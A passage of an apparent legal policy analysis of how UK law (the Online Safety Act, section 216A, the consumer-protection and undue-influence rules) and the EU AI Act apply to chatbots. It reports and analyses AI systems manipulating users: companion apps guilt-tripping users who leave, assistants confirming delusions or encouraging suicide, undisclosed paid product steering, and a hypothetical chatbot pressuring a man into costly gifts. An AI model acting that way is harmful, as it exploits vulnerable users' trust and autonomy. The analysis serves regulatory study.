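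Removing the draft duties probably contributed little to the lack of protection for chatbot users today. The duties applied to what users of the largest social platforms posted for each other, so they would not have covered a private conversation with an AI. They also defined harm by content, and the lists of harmful content that officials were likely to draw up would not easily have covered a chatbot that pleads with a user who says goodbye, or that agrees with a false belief for weeks.

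### What the largest platforms owe adults instead

Parliament replaced the dropped duties with rules for Category 1 services. These are user-to-user services that recommend content and have more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share content. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*, Category 1 services must give adults tools to limit their exposure to hateful or abusive content and to content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The tools, which adults can choose whether to use, include filters, warnings and ways to block other users. The services must also explain their own rules clearly and enforce them consistently.

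Adults do not yet benefit from most of this. The duties to offer these tools will not apply until Ofcom's code is final and in force, and Ofcom has promised final versions by mid-2027. A company can also appeal against its place on the register, which suspends the extra duties until the appeal ends (Ofcom, *FAQs*, 2026).

The eleven Category 1 services are Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Quora, Reddit, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X and YouTube. None is primarily a chatbot, though several have chatbots built in. A filter might hide an abusive reply from Grok that another user had prompted and posted. But the tools sort content by subject, which is a poor way to catch manipulation. For example, a message that makes a user feel guilty for going to bed does not mention suicide, eating disorders or any of the other listed subjects.

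ChatGPT Search is in Category 2A, the group for large search services, and does not have to offer these tools. Its extra duties include protection against fraudulent advertising, for which Ofcom has proposed a code with 40 measures. This protection may become useful as assistants carry more advertising, but it concerns scams, and an honest seller who pays for a favourable recommendation does not commit fraud just by doing so. Smaller companion apps will not reach either category unless they grow a great deal, but any that the Act covers still have the basic duties about illegal content.

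### The Grok investigation

The limits of the scope test became a public controversy in January 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether the company had properly assessed the risk of illegal content on its platform, tried to prevent people from seeing it and taken it down quickly.

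Grok was also available as a separate service from its developer, xAI. Ofcom said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on that service, because images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless users can share them with each other on the service. It could examine only whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography. Ofcom could therefore act on an illegal image made by Grok on one service but not on the other. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, separately opened an investigation into both companies.

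The X investigation was still open when Ofcom updated it on 14 October 2026. Ofcom had found that accounts without proof of age could still access some age-restricted pornography on X. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children, without making findings, and concentrated on illegal content. The government has taken a power to extend the illegal-content duties to more chatbots, and in December 2026 it began consulting on how to use that power, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

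Grok was an easier case for regulation in most respects. The images were visible, many were plainly criminal, and the victims were mostly people other than the user, who had good reason to complain. None of this applies when a chatbot manipulates an adult user. Rei-Anderson argues that even the word "loophole" understates the problem, because Parliament built the Act around the spread of content between people, whereas a chatbot can harm its user directly with words that are neither illegal nor harmful in themselves. He also warns that a duty to find illegal content in chatbot conversations could push companies to monitor them, which would reduce users' privacy. The loss could be considerable, because people tell chatbots things they would not post on X.

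### The Act applied to the five situations

The suicide situation comes closest to the Act's protection, but the outcome depends on technical details that would mean nothing to the user. If the assistant is a standalone chatbot, the Act does not apply. If the assistant can search the web, the service has duties, but any encouragement to die that the assistant writes itself is probably not search content. If it presents a forum post that urges readers to kill themselves as a search result, the post may well be illegal content, since its human author probably intended the encouragement. A character that another user designed to promote suicide might also qualify, if Ofcom is right about private chats with such characters. In the ordinary case, where a company's model produces the encouragement and nobody intended it, the adult user has no clear protection.

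The Act offers even less protection to a user whose delusion the assistant confirms. Agreeing with someone who wrongly believes that the neighbours are spying on them is not a crime, and no one at the company may know that the assistant is doing it. The conversation becomes dangerous through a gradual build-up, which the Act's test does not capture because it starts with whether particular content amounts to an offence.

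The Act is a little more likely to cover inaccurate claims about a candidate. If a foreign government had arranged for the assistant to make them, the foreign interference offence could apply. Election law also makes it an offence to publish certain false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result, and the candidate might count as the individual victim whom the Act requires. Both offences require a person with the necessary purpose, and here the assistant may simply have been wrong. Even if there were such a person, the claims would have to reach the voter through search results or another user's post.

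The shopping assistant has probably searched several websites for mattresses, so it may well be a search service, but that does little to help the buyer. Everything it said about the mattress may have been true, and concealing a commission is fraud only if it was done dishonestly and, depending on the form of fraud, involved a misleading statement or an abuse of position. The more natural complaint is that the seller's payment was a hidden commercial influence, but Parliament excluded the unfair-trading offences that might cover it.

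It is not an offence for a companion app to send messages begging its user to stay. If the app is a standalone chatbot that cannot generate pornography, Ofcom has no power to regulate it under the Act. If the app lets users share characters, the Act covers the platform, but the messages are still lawful, and no duty to adults requires the company to remove them.

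## The UK plan to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act

The UK government plans to end the exemption for standalone chatbots. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 216A to the Online Safety Act, giving ministers the power to do this, and in December 2026 they began consulting on how to use it. The new rules could cover almost every chatbot that people in the UK use. But they would concern illegal content and crime, so they would do little to protect adults from lawful manipulation by chatbots.

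### What section 216A allows

Section 216A lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act through regulations, but does not itself regulate any chatbot. Regulations are a form of law that ministers draft and that takes much less parliamentary time than an Act. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them, but in practice can only accept or reject them as a whole.

The power applies to AI services, defined as internet services that can generate content with AI, or have a part that can, however little of their content comes from AI. ChatGPT and Replika clearly qualify, and so would a bank's website with an AI help assistant. The Act's current coverage of chatbots mostly depends on whether they search the web or let users share their output, but the power applies either way. The definition also includes services that the Act already covers in part, so new duties could apply to a private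 conversation with Grok on X.

A model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer is probably not an AI service, because nobody provides it over the internet. This could become a significant gap, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training can make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

Ministers can give AI services the same or similar illegal-content duties as social networks and search engines. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and let users report such content and make complaints. Ministers can also require AI services to deal with illegal content of every kind, whereas a social network's duty to prevent people from encountering illegal content covers only priority offences. They can extend the duties on fraudulent advertising to AI services, and let Ofcom use its existing powers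 to demand information from them and fine them. The regulations can cover services based abroad that have sufficient links with the UK, which matters because many of the largest chatbot companies are American.

All of this must serve at least one of two purposes. One is to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, such as an image of child sexual abuse. The other is to reduce the risk of harm from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. For example, a fraudster might ask an assistant to write affectionate messages to a lonely widower, which could facilitate fraud even if the messages looked harmless by themselves.

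Neither purpose covers lawful manipulation. A minister could not use section 216A to stop companion apps from pleading with adults to stay in a conversation, because the plea is not illegal content and does not help anyone commit a crime. The regulations can cover chatbot design, but only in connection with illegal content or priority offences.

Section 216A also forbids ministers to amend section 234 of the Online Safety Act, which defines harm as physical or psychological harm. Ministers therefore cannot add financial loss, or the loss of a free choice at an election, as harms in their own right. This restriction matters less to someone whom a chatbot has made distressed or dependent, since psychological harm is already a broad term, but the requirement of illegality excludes that person.

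### Whether a chatbot's own words can be illegal

Extending the Act to more services does not settle whether their output is illegal. Most of the relevant offences require a guilty state of mind, and whoever controls a chatbot usually does not intend any particular reply.

This leaves uncertainty about, for example, whether chatbot output that encourages suicide is illegal. When the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced the consultation, it gave content that encourages or assists suicide as an example of the illegal content that some chatbots can produce. But *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, gives material that encourages people to take their own lives as an example of content that is dangerous but not illegal. Both descriptions can be right, because the same words may be criminal when a person writes them to encourage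 a death and lawful when a model produces them without anyone intending to encourage one.

Section 216A lets ministers reduce the uncertainty by amending any provision of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot or an automated tool. They could, for example, tell providers to judge a chatbot's words as if a person had written them deliberately. This seems to be within the power, because Parliament expressly allowed changes to the rules on bots and would have had little reason to do so if ministers could not address the problem of intention. A company might still object that content nobody intended is arguably not illegal in the first place. The department's announcement does not mention such a change. For adults, the change could matter more than the extension to standalone chatbots, because it would also help users of services that the Act already covers.

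### The amendments that would have made unsafe chatbots a crime

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted Parliament to create criminal offences instead of relying on future regulations. One of her proposals, amendment 422D, appears in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a record of the Lords debate in March 2026. The amendment would have criminalised creating or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content, including language that promotes terrorism or encourages activity that threatens public safety. It would also have criminalised supplying a chatbot without assessing the risk of such content, or releasing one without acting on the risks found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.

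Amendment 422D was part of a larger set. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported Kidron, said in a speech published by Parallel Parliament that the amendments would also outlaw coercive design and make senior technology executives personally liable. Most of the debate was about children, particularly Sewell Setzer, an American teenager who died by suicide after a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. However, 422D defined a chatbot by its human-like conversation and did not depend on the user's age.

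An advantage of this approach was that prosecutors could have relied on what the product did and what the company failed to check, without proving that anyone intended a particular message. But the main offence in amendment 422D had no exception for a company that had taken every reasonable precaution. Almost any capable chatbot will produce forbidden content if enough people try to trick it, so nearly every provider might have been committing a crime. The offences of failing to assess and reduce risks were easier to justify, because a careful company could have avoided them.

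Kidron argued that the government's alternative covered only illegal harms and did not deal with coercion. She also objected that Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints, and that the police cannot pursue a chatbot because they do not recognise it as a person. The power was very wide as drafted, but she said officials had told her they meant to narrow it later and could not guarantee that the final rules would include generative AI. Lord Hanson of Flint, the Home Office minister, replied that the government shared her aim and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable way to achieve it. He said ministers would consult first and the House could reject their proposals.

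The enacted text of section 216A shows that Kidron was right about coercion. She exaggerated in claiming that Parliament would have no oversight, but voting on finished regulations is a much weaker check than being able to amend them. The government had a reasonable case for consulting before it created a prison sentence. Its answer on complaints was weaker, because someone harmed by a chatbot still cannot ask Ofcom to resolve their individual case.

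### How Parliament resolved the dispute

The Lords approved the criminal offence on 18 March 2026, as Patricia Figueiredo reported in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing* (2026). They also agreed to the government's power the same day, by 83 votes to 64, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The Bill therefore went back to the House of Commons with both measures, which address the same problem in different ways.

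The Commons considered the amendments on 14 April. In the debate, published by Parallel Parliament, the Conservative MP Dame Caroline Dinenage argued that AI products should be designed to be safe before they reach the market, an approach she credited to Kidron. But the Commons, where the government had a large majority, rejected the offences. Ministers offered instead to report to Parliament on their progress towards making regulations.

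Kidron called this "process not action" and asked the Lords to insist on her amendments, as Parallel Parliament records. On 16 April the Lords refused by 121 votes to 115. UK Parliament's division list shows that Labour peers cast 117 of the 121 votes against her, while 46 Conservatives, 37 Liberal Democrats and 23 independent crossbenchers supported her.

The amendments fell with that vote, so the Crime and Policing Act contains no general offence of supplying an unsafe chatbot. The Act retains the power in section 248 and the promised report, which section 249 requires by 31 December 2026 unless ministers present draft regulations first. Articles from March and early April can be misleading because the Bill contained the offence for about four weeks.

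The Act did create narrower offences. According to Stephenson Harwood, it is now a crime to make or supply "nudification tools", which produce nude images of people. Section 250 also makes a company guilty of an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A company could therefore be liable if an executive deliberately released a chatbot to defraud its users. The section does not apply if no manager has committed a crime, as is usually the case when a model behaves badly by accident.

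### The December 2026 consultation

The government published its consultation on 8 December 2026. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the government is asking how, not whether, to extend the Act. Ministers propose a new category of AI services that Ofcom would oversee. This seems more sensible than stretching the definition of a user-to-user or search service to cover standalone chatbots, which are neither.

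The proposals cover far more than chatbots. The department lists generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf, such as by sending emails or making purchases. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists companion chatbots and code generators, and reports that ministers are considering targeted exemptions. Exempting a shop's customer-service assistant, for example, would probably weaken users' protection only slightly. An exemption based on company size could weaken it much more, since a small companion app may have few users but hold a great deal of information about each of them.

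According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, each provider would have to assess how likely its service is to generate illegal content and reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could investigate companies that did not, and fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Other regulated services face the same maximum.

The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to put regulations before Parliament later that year. It has not given a date for the duties to begin. The original illegal-content duties took effect about 17 months after the Online Safety Act became law, partly because Ofcom had to prepare codes and guidance first. A similar delay would leave standalone chatbots outside the rules until 2028.

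According to the department's announcement, chatbots are hard to regulate because they talk to one person in private, often for hours. The same conditions enable manipulation, but the proposed remedy covers only illegal content. It also carries the privacy risk that Rei-Anderson raised, since a company cannot easily prevent illegal replies without some automated checking of private conversations. That loss of privacy is easier to justify when the aim is to detect child abuse material than it would be if companies had to search every conversation for signs of emotional pressure.

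The government has also set up a taskforce, chaired by Professor John Collomosse, to recommend how services should label AI content. Labels may help people recognise a fake video, but they are unlikely to protect chatbot users from persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an AI label and found that it made no meaningful difference.

### Protections that stop at 18

Ministers have accepted that chatbots can harm children without producing anything illegal. According to the law firm CMS, the government's 2026 consultation on children's lives online referred to two fast-track powers it had recently announced. One became section 216A. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act inserted the other into the Online Safety Act as section 214A. Stephenson Harwood expects that the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act may go some way towards addressing risks to children beyond illegal content, but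 adults have no equivalent protection.

The consultation on children closed on 26 May 2026, and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the Commons about the government's next steps on 8 September, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). The News International reports that the plans for chatbots include compulsory breaks in use and a ban on sexual interactions with under-18s. The ban would go further than the existing age-check duty, which covers pornographic images, video and audio but not text-only conversations.

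| Protection | Under-18s | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal-content duties on services the Act covers now | Yes | Yes |
| Illegal-content duties on standalone chatbots | Planned | Planned |
| Duties about lawful but harmful content on covered services | Yes | No |
| Power to deal with wider risks (section 214A) | Yes | No |
| Ban on sexual interactions with chatbots | Planned | No |
| Compulsory breaks in use | Planned | No |

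The compulsory breaks are the measure most relevant to manipulation because they limit how long a conversation can run uninterrupted, whatever the chatbot writes. If a companion app persuaded a 17-year-old to stay for another hour, a break might interrupt the conversation. The user would lose that protection at 18, even if the app and its messages stayed the same.

There are good reasons not to extend every rule to adults. An adult may want to talk all night or have a sexual conversation with a chatbot, and the state needs a strong justification to prevent it. The evidence for such limits is not strong. Kirk and colleagues found no measurable difference in emotional or social health after four weeks between people who used warm and cool versions of an AI. But a law could require companion apps to let users leave without pressuring them to stay, which would not take away any freedom adults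 are likely to value. The case for limiting this protection to minors is weak, since the experiments on pressure when users say goodbye involved adults.

Kidron told the Lords that Character.AI restricted its chatbot to over-18s after Sewell Setzer's death. An age limit like this protects children if the age checks work, but it does not by itself make the chatbot safer for adults.

Political pressure still mostly concerns children. On 9 December, the day after the consultation opened, a cross-party group of MPs and peers called for stronger regulation of AI services used by children and for more consistent teaching about AI, according to PoliticsHome's *Cross-Party MPs And Peers Demand Stronger Regulation Of AI Used By Children* (2026).

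### The five situations under the plan

Of the five situations, only the one involving suicide would change much. Ofcom could regulate the assistant whether or not it searched the web, and the provider would have to assess and reduce the risk of content that illegally encourages suicide. A reply that encouraged suicide might still not be illegal if nobody intended it. But a company's safeguard against such replies is unlikely to depend on anyone's state of mind, so the duty could protect users even if it remained unclear whether those replies were illegal. The user or a bereaved family would still have to go to court for compensation.

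In the politics situation, the Act could apply under the plan to inaccurate claims that the assistant wrote itself, even if the voter did not encounter them in search results or another user's post. The claims would still have to amount to an offence, such as foreign interference or a deliberate false statement about a candidate's character, so the rules would not cover an assistant that simply got the facts wrong.

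The plan would probably not help the mattress buyer. The regulations could extend the duties on fraudulent advertising to AI services, but a hidden commission is not necessarily fraud. The Act defines harm as physical or psychological, which does not include paying too much for a mattress, and ministers cannot change that definition.

In the goodbye situation, the plan would give Ofcom authority over the companion app, but not the power to stop it pleading with users to stay. The provider would have to check whether the app might produce illegal content, and could fully meet that duty while the app still told users that leaving is unkind.

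The user with a delusion would be in much the same position, because agreeing with a false belief is not an offence. The plan might make a difference if the user acted on the belief, for instance by asking the assistant to help threaten the neighbours. The provider could then have a duty to reduce the risk that its service facilitates a priority offence, but that duty would exist mainly to protect the neighbours.

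## UK consumer law and undue influence

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* bans unfair commercial practices, replacing 2008 regulations that came from EU law. The unfair-trading offences that the Online Safety Act leaves out are part of this ban. It applies whether or not a chatbot searches the web, and it can cover manipulation that nobody at the company intended. But most of its tests require an effect on a consumer's decision about a product, so it protects people's spending much better than their beliefs, feelings or votes.

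### What an enforcer must prove

A commercial practice can be an act or an omission before, during or after a sale, and can concern a business's own product or another company's. Services and digital content count as products. A business that provides services in exchange for personal data can be a trader, according to *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), the general guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), so a chatbot can be covered even if it is free.

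The Act has four general tests of unfairness. Under each, an enforcer must prove the conduct described in the table and that the practice was likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken.

| Type of unfairness | What the trader must have done |
|---|---|
| Misleading action | Mainly, given false information or presented true information deceptively, on a matter relevant to a transactional decision |
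| Misleading omission | Left out or obscured information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or failed to make a commercial purpose clear |
| Aggressive practice | Used harassment, coercion or undue influence |
| Lack of professional diligence | Fallen short of the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, by the standards of honest market practice or good faith |

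Undue influence is the closest of these to manipulation. It occurs when a trader exploits a position of power to put pressure on a consumer in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Under the CMA's general guidance, a trader's expertise or a consumer's unfamiliarity with technology can create a position of power, and the pressure can be psychological. The enforcer must also consider factors such as the timing of the practice and whether it exploits a vulnerability.

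The professional diligence test is a fallback for practices that the other tests do not cover. A trader cannot defend bad faith by showing that its competitors behave the same way. This matters for companion apps because De Freitas and colleagues found that most of the ones they audited put pressure on users who were leaving.

None of the four tests requires proof that the trader meant to mislead or pressure anyone. Most of the related criminal offences don't either, although a company has a defence if the breach resulted from, for example, an accident and it had taken all reasonable precautions. The offence of breaching professional diligence does require knowledge or recklessness, but the Act treats a trader as reckless if it never considered whether its conduct met that standard. A company therefore can't avoid liability for that offence merely by never examining how its chatbot behaves.

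The Act also lists 32 practices that are always unfair, whatever their effect on consumers. They include falsely claiming that an offer is about to end and explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be at risk if the consumer does not buy. The ban on the second practice covers one kind of guilt-tripping, but it does not cover a chatbot's claim that it will be lonely.

### The average consumer and the transactional decision

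The average consumer is a hypothetical person whom the Act assumes to be reasonably well informed and careful, so an enforcer does not have to produce a real customer who changed their mind. The Act also assumes that the average consumer does not know anything the trader has concealed, even if they could have discovered it elsewhere.

If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the test is its effect on an average member of that group. The same test applies if a group is particularly vulnerable to the practice and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this. People may be vulnerable because of their age, health, credulity or circumstances, and the CMA gives bereavement, divorce and the loss of a job as examples. A companion app that advertises to lonely people would probably be judged by its effect on an average lonely person. It is harder to argue that a general assistant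 with millions of users should be judged by its effect on a vulnerable group, but easier if the company knows that many users confide in the assistant when they are distressed.

A transactional decision, such as whether to buy a product or cancel a contract, does not have to lead to a transaction. The CMA interprets the term broadly, to include decisions as small as whether to visit a shop or click through on a website. The boundaries are not entirely settled. When the CMA consulted on its draft guidance, the law firm Linklaters (2025) asked it to clarify the meaning of "transactional decision", "average consumer" and "vulnerable consumer".

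### The CMA and AI agents

On 9 March 2026 the CMA published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses that use AI systems that can plan and carry out tasks. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A shop whose chatbot invents a refund policy therefore cannot simply blame the developer. The CMA advises businesses to test agents, have people monitor them, and correct problems quickly, especially when an agent deals with vulnerable customers.

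The CMA's accompanying research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, deals more directly with manipulation, warning that greater autonomy for agents may increase the risk of manipulation and of consumers losing control over their choices. It also warns that agents may steer people towards products that are more profitable for a business but less suited to the customer. These warnings are not findings against particular companies.

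The CMA can decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law. It can then fine the company up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to compensate customers. It can also act against foreign companies that direct their business at UK consumers. Local trading standards authorities have a duty to enforce the rules but cannot impose these fines themselves.

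By late November 2026 the CMA had not announced any enforcement case against an AI assistant for manipulation. Emma Cochrane, its head of consumer protection, reported in *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers. The AI-related case she describes is about how Microsoft told customers about changes to their Microsoft 365 subscriptions, including the addition of its Copilot assistant. It does not concern anything Copilot told them.

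On 24 November, the day Meta launched its personal AI agent Muse in the UK, the CMA (2026) announced that Meta had made its terms fairer after discussions with the regulator, and that it would review how Muse works in practice. The CMA also said that suppliers of such agents will always know far more than their customers about how the product works and what its risks are. That imbalance would be a useful starting point for arguing that an AI company holds a position of power.

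### The goodbye situation

The companion app's provider is a trader because it sells a subscription. The chatbot's plea is probably a commercial practice, since it occurs while the provider is supplying the service. The harder questions are whether the plea is aggressive and whether it affects a transactional decision.

The provider plausibly has a position of power if its app has learned when the user is lonely. Telling someone who is trying to leave that it is unkind to go is psychological pressure. Guilt can be enough. The CMA's examples of aggressive practices include a funeral director pressing a bereaved relative to buy a more expensive coffin to avoid bringing "shame" on the family. But the plea probably does not significantly limit the user's ability to make an informed decision. The user knows what time it is and can close the app, and the plea in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment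 delayed people only briefly.

A claim based on professional diligence looks more promising because it does not require proof that the company held a position of power or significantly limited the user's judgement. The CMA could argue that a company does not act in good faith when it makes customers feel guilty for going to bed. It could also cite the wellness app in the audit, which never used this tactic.

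The CMA would still have to identify a transactional decision. Keeping the subscription is one, but De Freitas and colleagues' findings suggest that guilt may drive customers away instead. Even that might help the CMA, because cancelling is also a transactional decision and the Act does not require the decision to benefit the trader. One of the CMA's examples of poor professional diligence is a builder whose leaking roof forces the customer to hire someone else. A court might, however, hesitate to penalise a company for annoying its customers so much that they left.

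The case would be much stronger if the chatbot pleaded with users who were trying to cancel their subscriptions. The CMA gives a similar example of an aggressive practice, in which a retailer makes customers click repeatedly to end a contract and shows them unnecessary messages about the risks of ending it. According to Cochrane, new rules due in January 2027 will make subscriptions easier to cancel. They are unlikely to help users who want to keep the app but end a conversation so they can sleep.

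Ministers could act more directly under section 242 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which lets them add to the list of practices that are always unfair, with Parliament's approval but without a new Act. If they added emotional pressure on users who try to end a conversation, the CMA would no longer have to prove an effect on anyone's decision. Adding the practice would not make it a criminal offence, which seems appropriate for conduct of this kind.

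### The shopping situation

The mattress buyer has a much better case. The definition of a commercial practice expressly includes promoting another trader's product, and buying a mattress is plainly a transactional decision. The buyer must still show that the assistant misled them and that this was likely to affect the average consumer's choice.

Failing to disclose the seller's payment is probably a misleading omission, either because the average consumer needs to know about it or because the assistant has not made its commercial purpose clear. The CMA's guidance on AI agents gives the example of a service whose agent recommends deals, and advises the service to disclose any links with suppliers and how it ranks results. Mentioning the payment only deep in the terms and conditions would probably not be enough, because the Act treats information as omitted if the consumer is unlikely to see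 it.

A company could argue that disclosing the payment would not have changed the average consumer's decision, citing the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which warnings and "Sponsored" labels made little difference to what shoppers chose. The CMA could reply that the practice includes the steering as well as the failure to disclose, and that steering had a large effect in the same experiment. It could add that a fuller disclosure might have worked better, as it did for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. The CMA's reply seems stronger, but the outcome could depend on whether its description of the practice includes the steering.

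Another route, which would avoid the argument about causation, is the list of practices that are always unfair. The list includes using editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that a trader has paid for it. The CMA applies this to social media influencers. A personalised reply from an assistant has a similar effect to an influencer's recommendation, but it is uncertain whether a private conversation counts as "the media".

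The buyer's position is weaker than the CMA's. Until new regulations replace them, consumers keep their rights under the 2008 regulations to undo a contract, get a discount or claim damages. Those rights cover misleading actions and aggressive practices, but not omissions. The buyer would therefore have to show that the overall presentation was deceptive, for instance because the assistant described its choice as impartial. Even then, the claim would ordinarily be against the seller the buyer contracted with, and the buyer may have lost very little.

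### Whether using a free chatbot counts

Many people never pay for the chatbots they use. If a free companion app pressures someone to keep talking, that person has no subscription to renew, so the case may depend on whether continuing to use the app counts as a transactional decision.

Deciding to continue a conversation with a chatbot is arguably a transactional decision. The Act covers decisions about the supply of a product and about whether to keep it, and does not require payment. A person who stays in the conversation accepts more of a digital service, and may give the company personal data or see more advertising in return. If clicking through a website can be a transactional decision, it seems artificial to exclude sending another 50 messages.

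The counterargument is that a person who stays for another hour has decided how to spend the evening, not whether to have the product. Clicking through a shop's website may lead to a purchase, but another message may lead only to more conversation. If every extra minute counted, the law might also cover television cliffhangers and novels with short chapters. An enforcer would still have to prove that the practice was misleading, aggressive or careless, which weakens the objection because a cliffhanger is usually none of these.

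The broad interpretation fits the wording and the CMA's examples fairly well, but relying on it would be risky until a court has considered it. The argument is safest where the pressure affects a more definite decision, such as whether to delete an account, share more data or upgrade when free messages run out.

### The delusion and politics situations

In the delusion situation, the assistant's replies may be a commercial practice because they are part of the service the company supplies. But a false statement about the neighbours is a misleading action only if it is relevant to a transactional decision. The professional diligence requirement fits better, since a reasonably careful provider would try to stop its assistant from confirming a delusion for weeks. The user's mental health could also make them a vulnerable consumer, but that changes only whose decision is considered. Both arguments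 still require a transactional decision, and the user buys nothing. A claim in the suicide situation would fail for much the same reason.

The result might be different if the user kept paying for the assistant because nobody else believed them, or bought security cameras on its advice. Either would be a transactional decision under the Act. This is a strange basis for protection, because the cost of the cameras would matter more under the legal test than the user's illness.

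The voter's case is weaker still, because a vote is not a decision about a product and a false claim about a candidate does not normally promote a product. The voter's best argument would be that the company advertised the assistant as a reliable source of election information when it was not. That could be a misleading action, because people might subscribe as a result. The CMA could stop the advertisement and fine the company, but the breach would be the false promise of reliability, not the influence on the vote.

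### Undue influence in English contract law

The older doctrine of undue influence lets English courts undo a contract or gift based on what happened between the two parties. It does not depend on the CMA or on the average consumer.

The leading case on undue influence is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2001. Most of the appeals in it involved wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' business debts. A claimant can prove undue influence directly, such as by showing improper pressure. Otherwise, the claimant can ask the court to infer it by proving that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, typically over the claimant's finances, and that the transaction calls for explanation because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it. The other party must then produce evidence that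 the claimant acted freely, such as proof of independent advice.

The law presumes that one party has influence over the other in some relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient. The relationship between a chatbot and its user is not one of them, so a user would have to prove a relationship of trust. But courts can recognise new categories, and the stronger party can be a company. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975), the Court of Appeal released an elderly farmer from a guarantee and a charge over his home because he had relied on his bank for advice and the bank had a conflicting interest.

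Suppose that a lonely man spends £30,000 of his savings on virtual gifts in a companion app, after its chatbot has spent months advising him about money and telling him that gifts prove his love. The sum calls for explanation. The app's provider designed the chatbot, controls it and received the money, so it is reasonable to attribute the chatbot's influence to the provider. The man would not necessarily have to prove that anyone at the company behaved dishonestly, since courts have applied the doctrine of undue influence to people who meant no harm. He may also have a complete record of the conversations, which few victims of human influence can produce.

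The provider would answer that he trusted a fictional character, not the company, and that its terms warned him not to rely on the chatbot for advice. It could also argue that he received the entertainment he paid for. The first argument is not very convincing, because a company that builds a character to win people's trust should not be able to keep the proceeds just because the character is fictional. The entertainment argument is harder to answer, because each side must normally give back what it received when a transaction is undone. Nobody can return months of conversation, although a court can sometimes adjust the sums instead. The man could also lose his claim if he waited too long after escaping the chatbot's influence.

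A court could therefore find that a provider stood in a relationship of trust with a user, but probably only on unusual facts. The doctrine of undue influence would seldom help users in the five test situations. Paying a monthly fee or buying a fairly priced mattress is not a transaction that calls for explanation, and a court cannot undo an hour's lost sleep, a false belief or a vote.

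## The EU AI Act ban on harmful manipulation and the Digital Services Act

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems, and the ban can apply to decisions about health, relationships or voting, which consumer law mostly doesn't cover. But the ban requires significant harm, and much of what companion apps and shopping assistants do to adults doesn't meet that threshold. Some relevant rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) don't require significant harm, but they cover only some chatbots.

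### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) applies both to companies that supply an AI system in the EU and to organisations that use one in their work. An authority must show four things:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".

- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.

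- This causes the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

- The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The Act does not define these techniques. The fullest official explanation is in the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

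Subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too briefly to notice, matter least for text chatbots. The European Commission describes manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances. The ban can protect someone who notices a manipulative technique but cannot resist it, which is important for guilt-tripping because it is rarely hidden. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information.

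The ban applies only if the system has, or is likely to have, a substantial effect on behaviour. Authorities normally consider the effect on the average member of the affected group, as in consumer law. If a system tailors its manipulation to each user, they can instead consider its effect on a particular person. This suits chatbots, since each user has a different conversation.

The Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and only in systems intended to change behaviour, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of commentaries from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. After amendments from the European Parliament, the final text also covered manipulative and deceptive techniques, as well as unintended effects.

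### Manipulation that nobody intended

The word "purposefully" seems to require that someone meant to manipulate. If so, the ban would not cover a company whose chatbot learned to manipulate in training without anyone intending it. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that manipulation is difficult to define under Article 5. A Sciences Po law clinic tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI for *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC. The report found that uncertainty about which practices the ban covers limits its use against companion apps.

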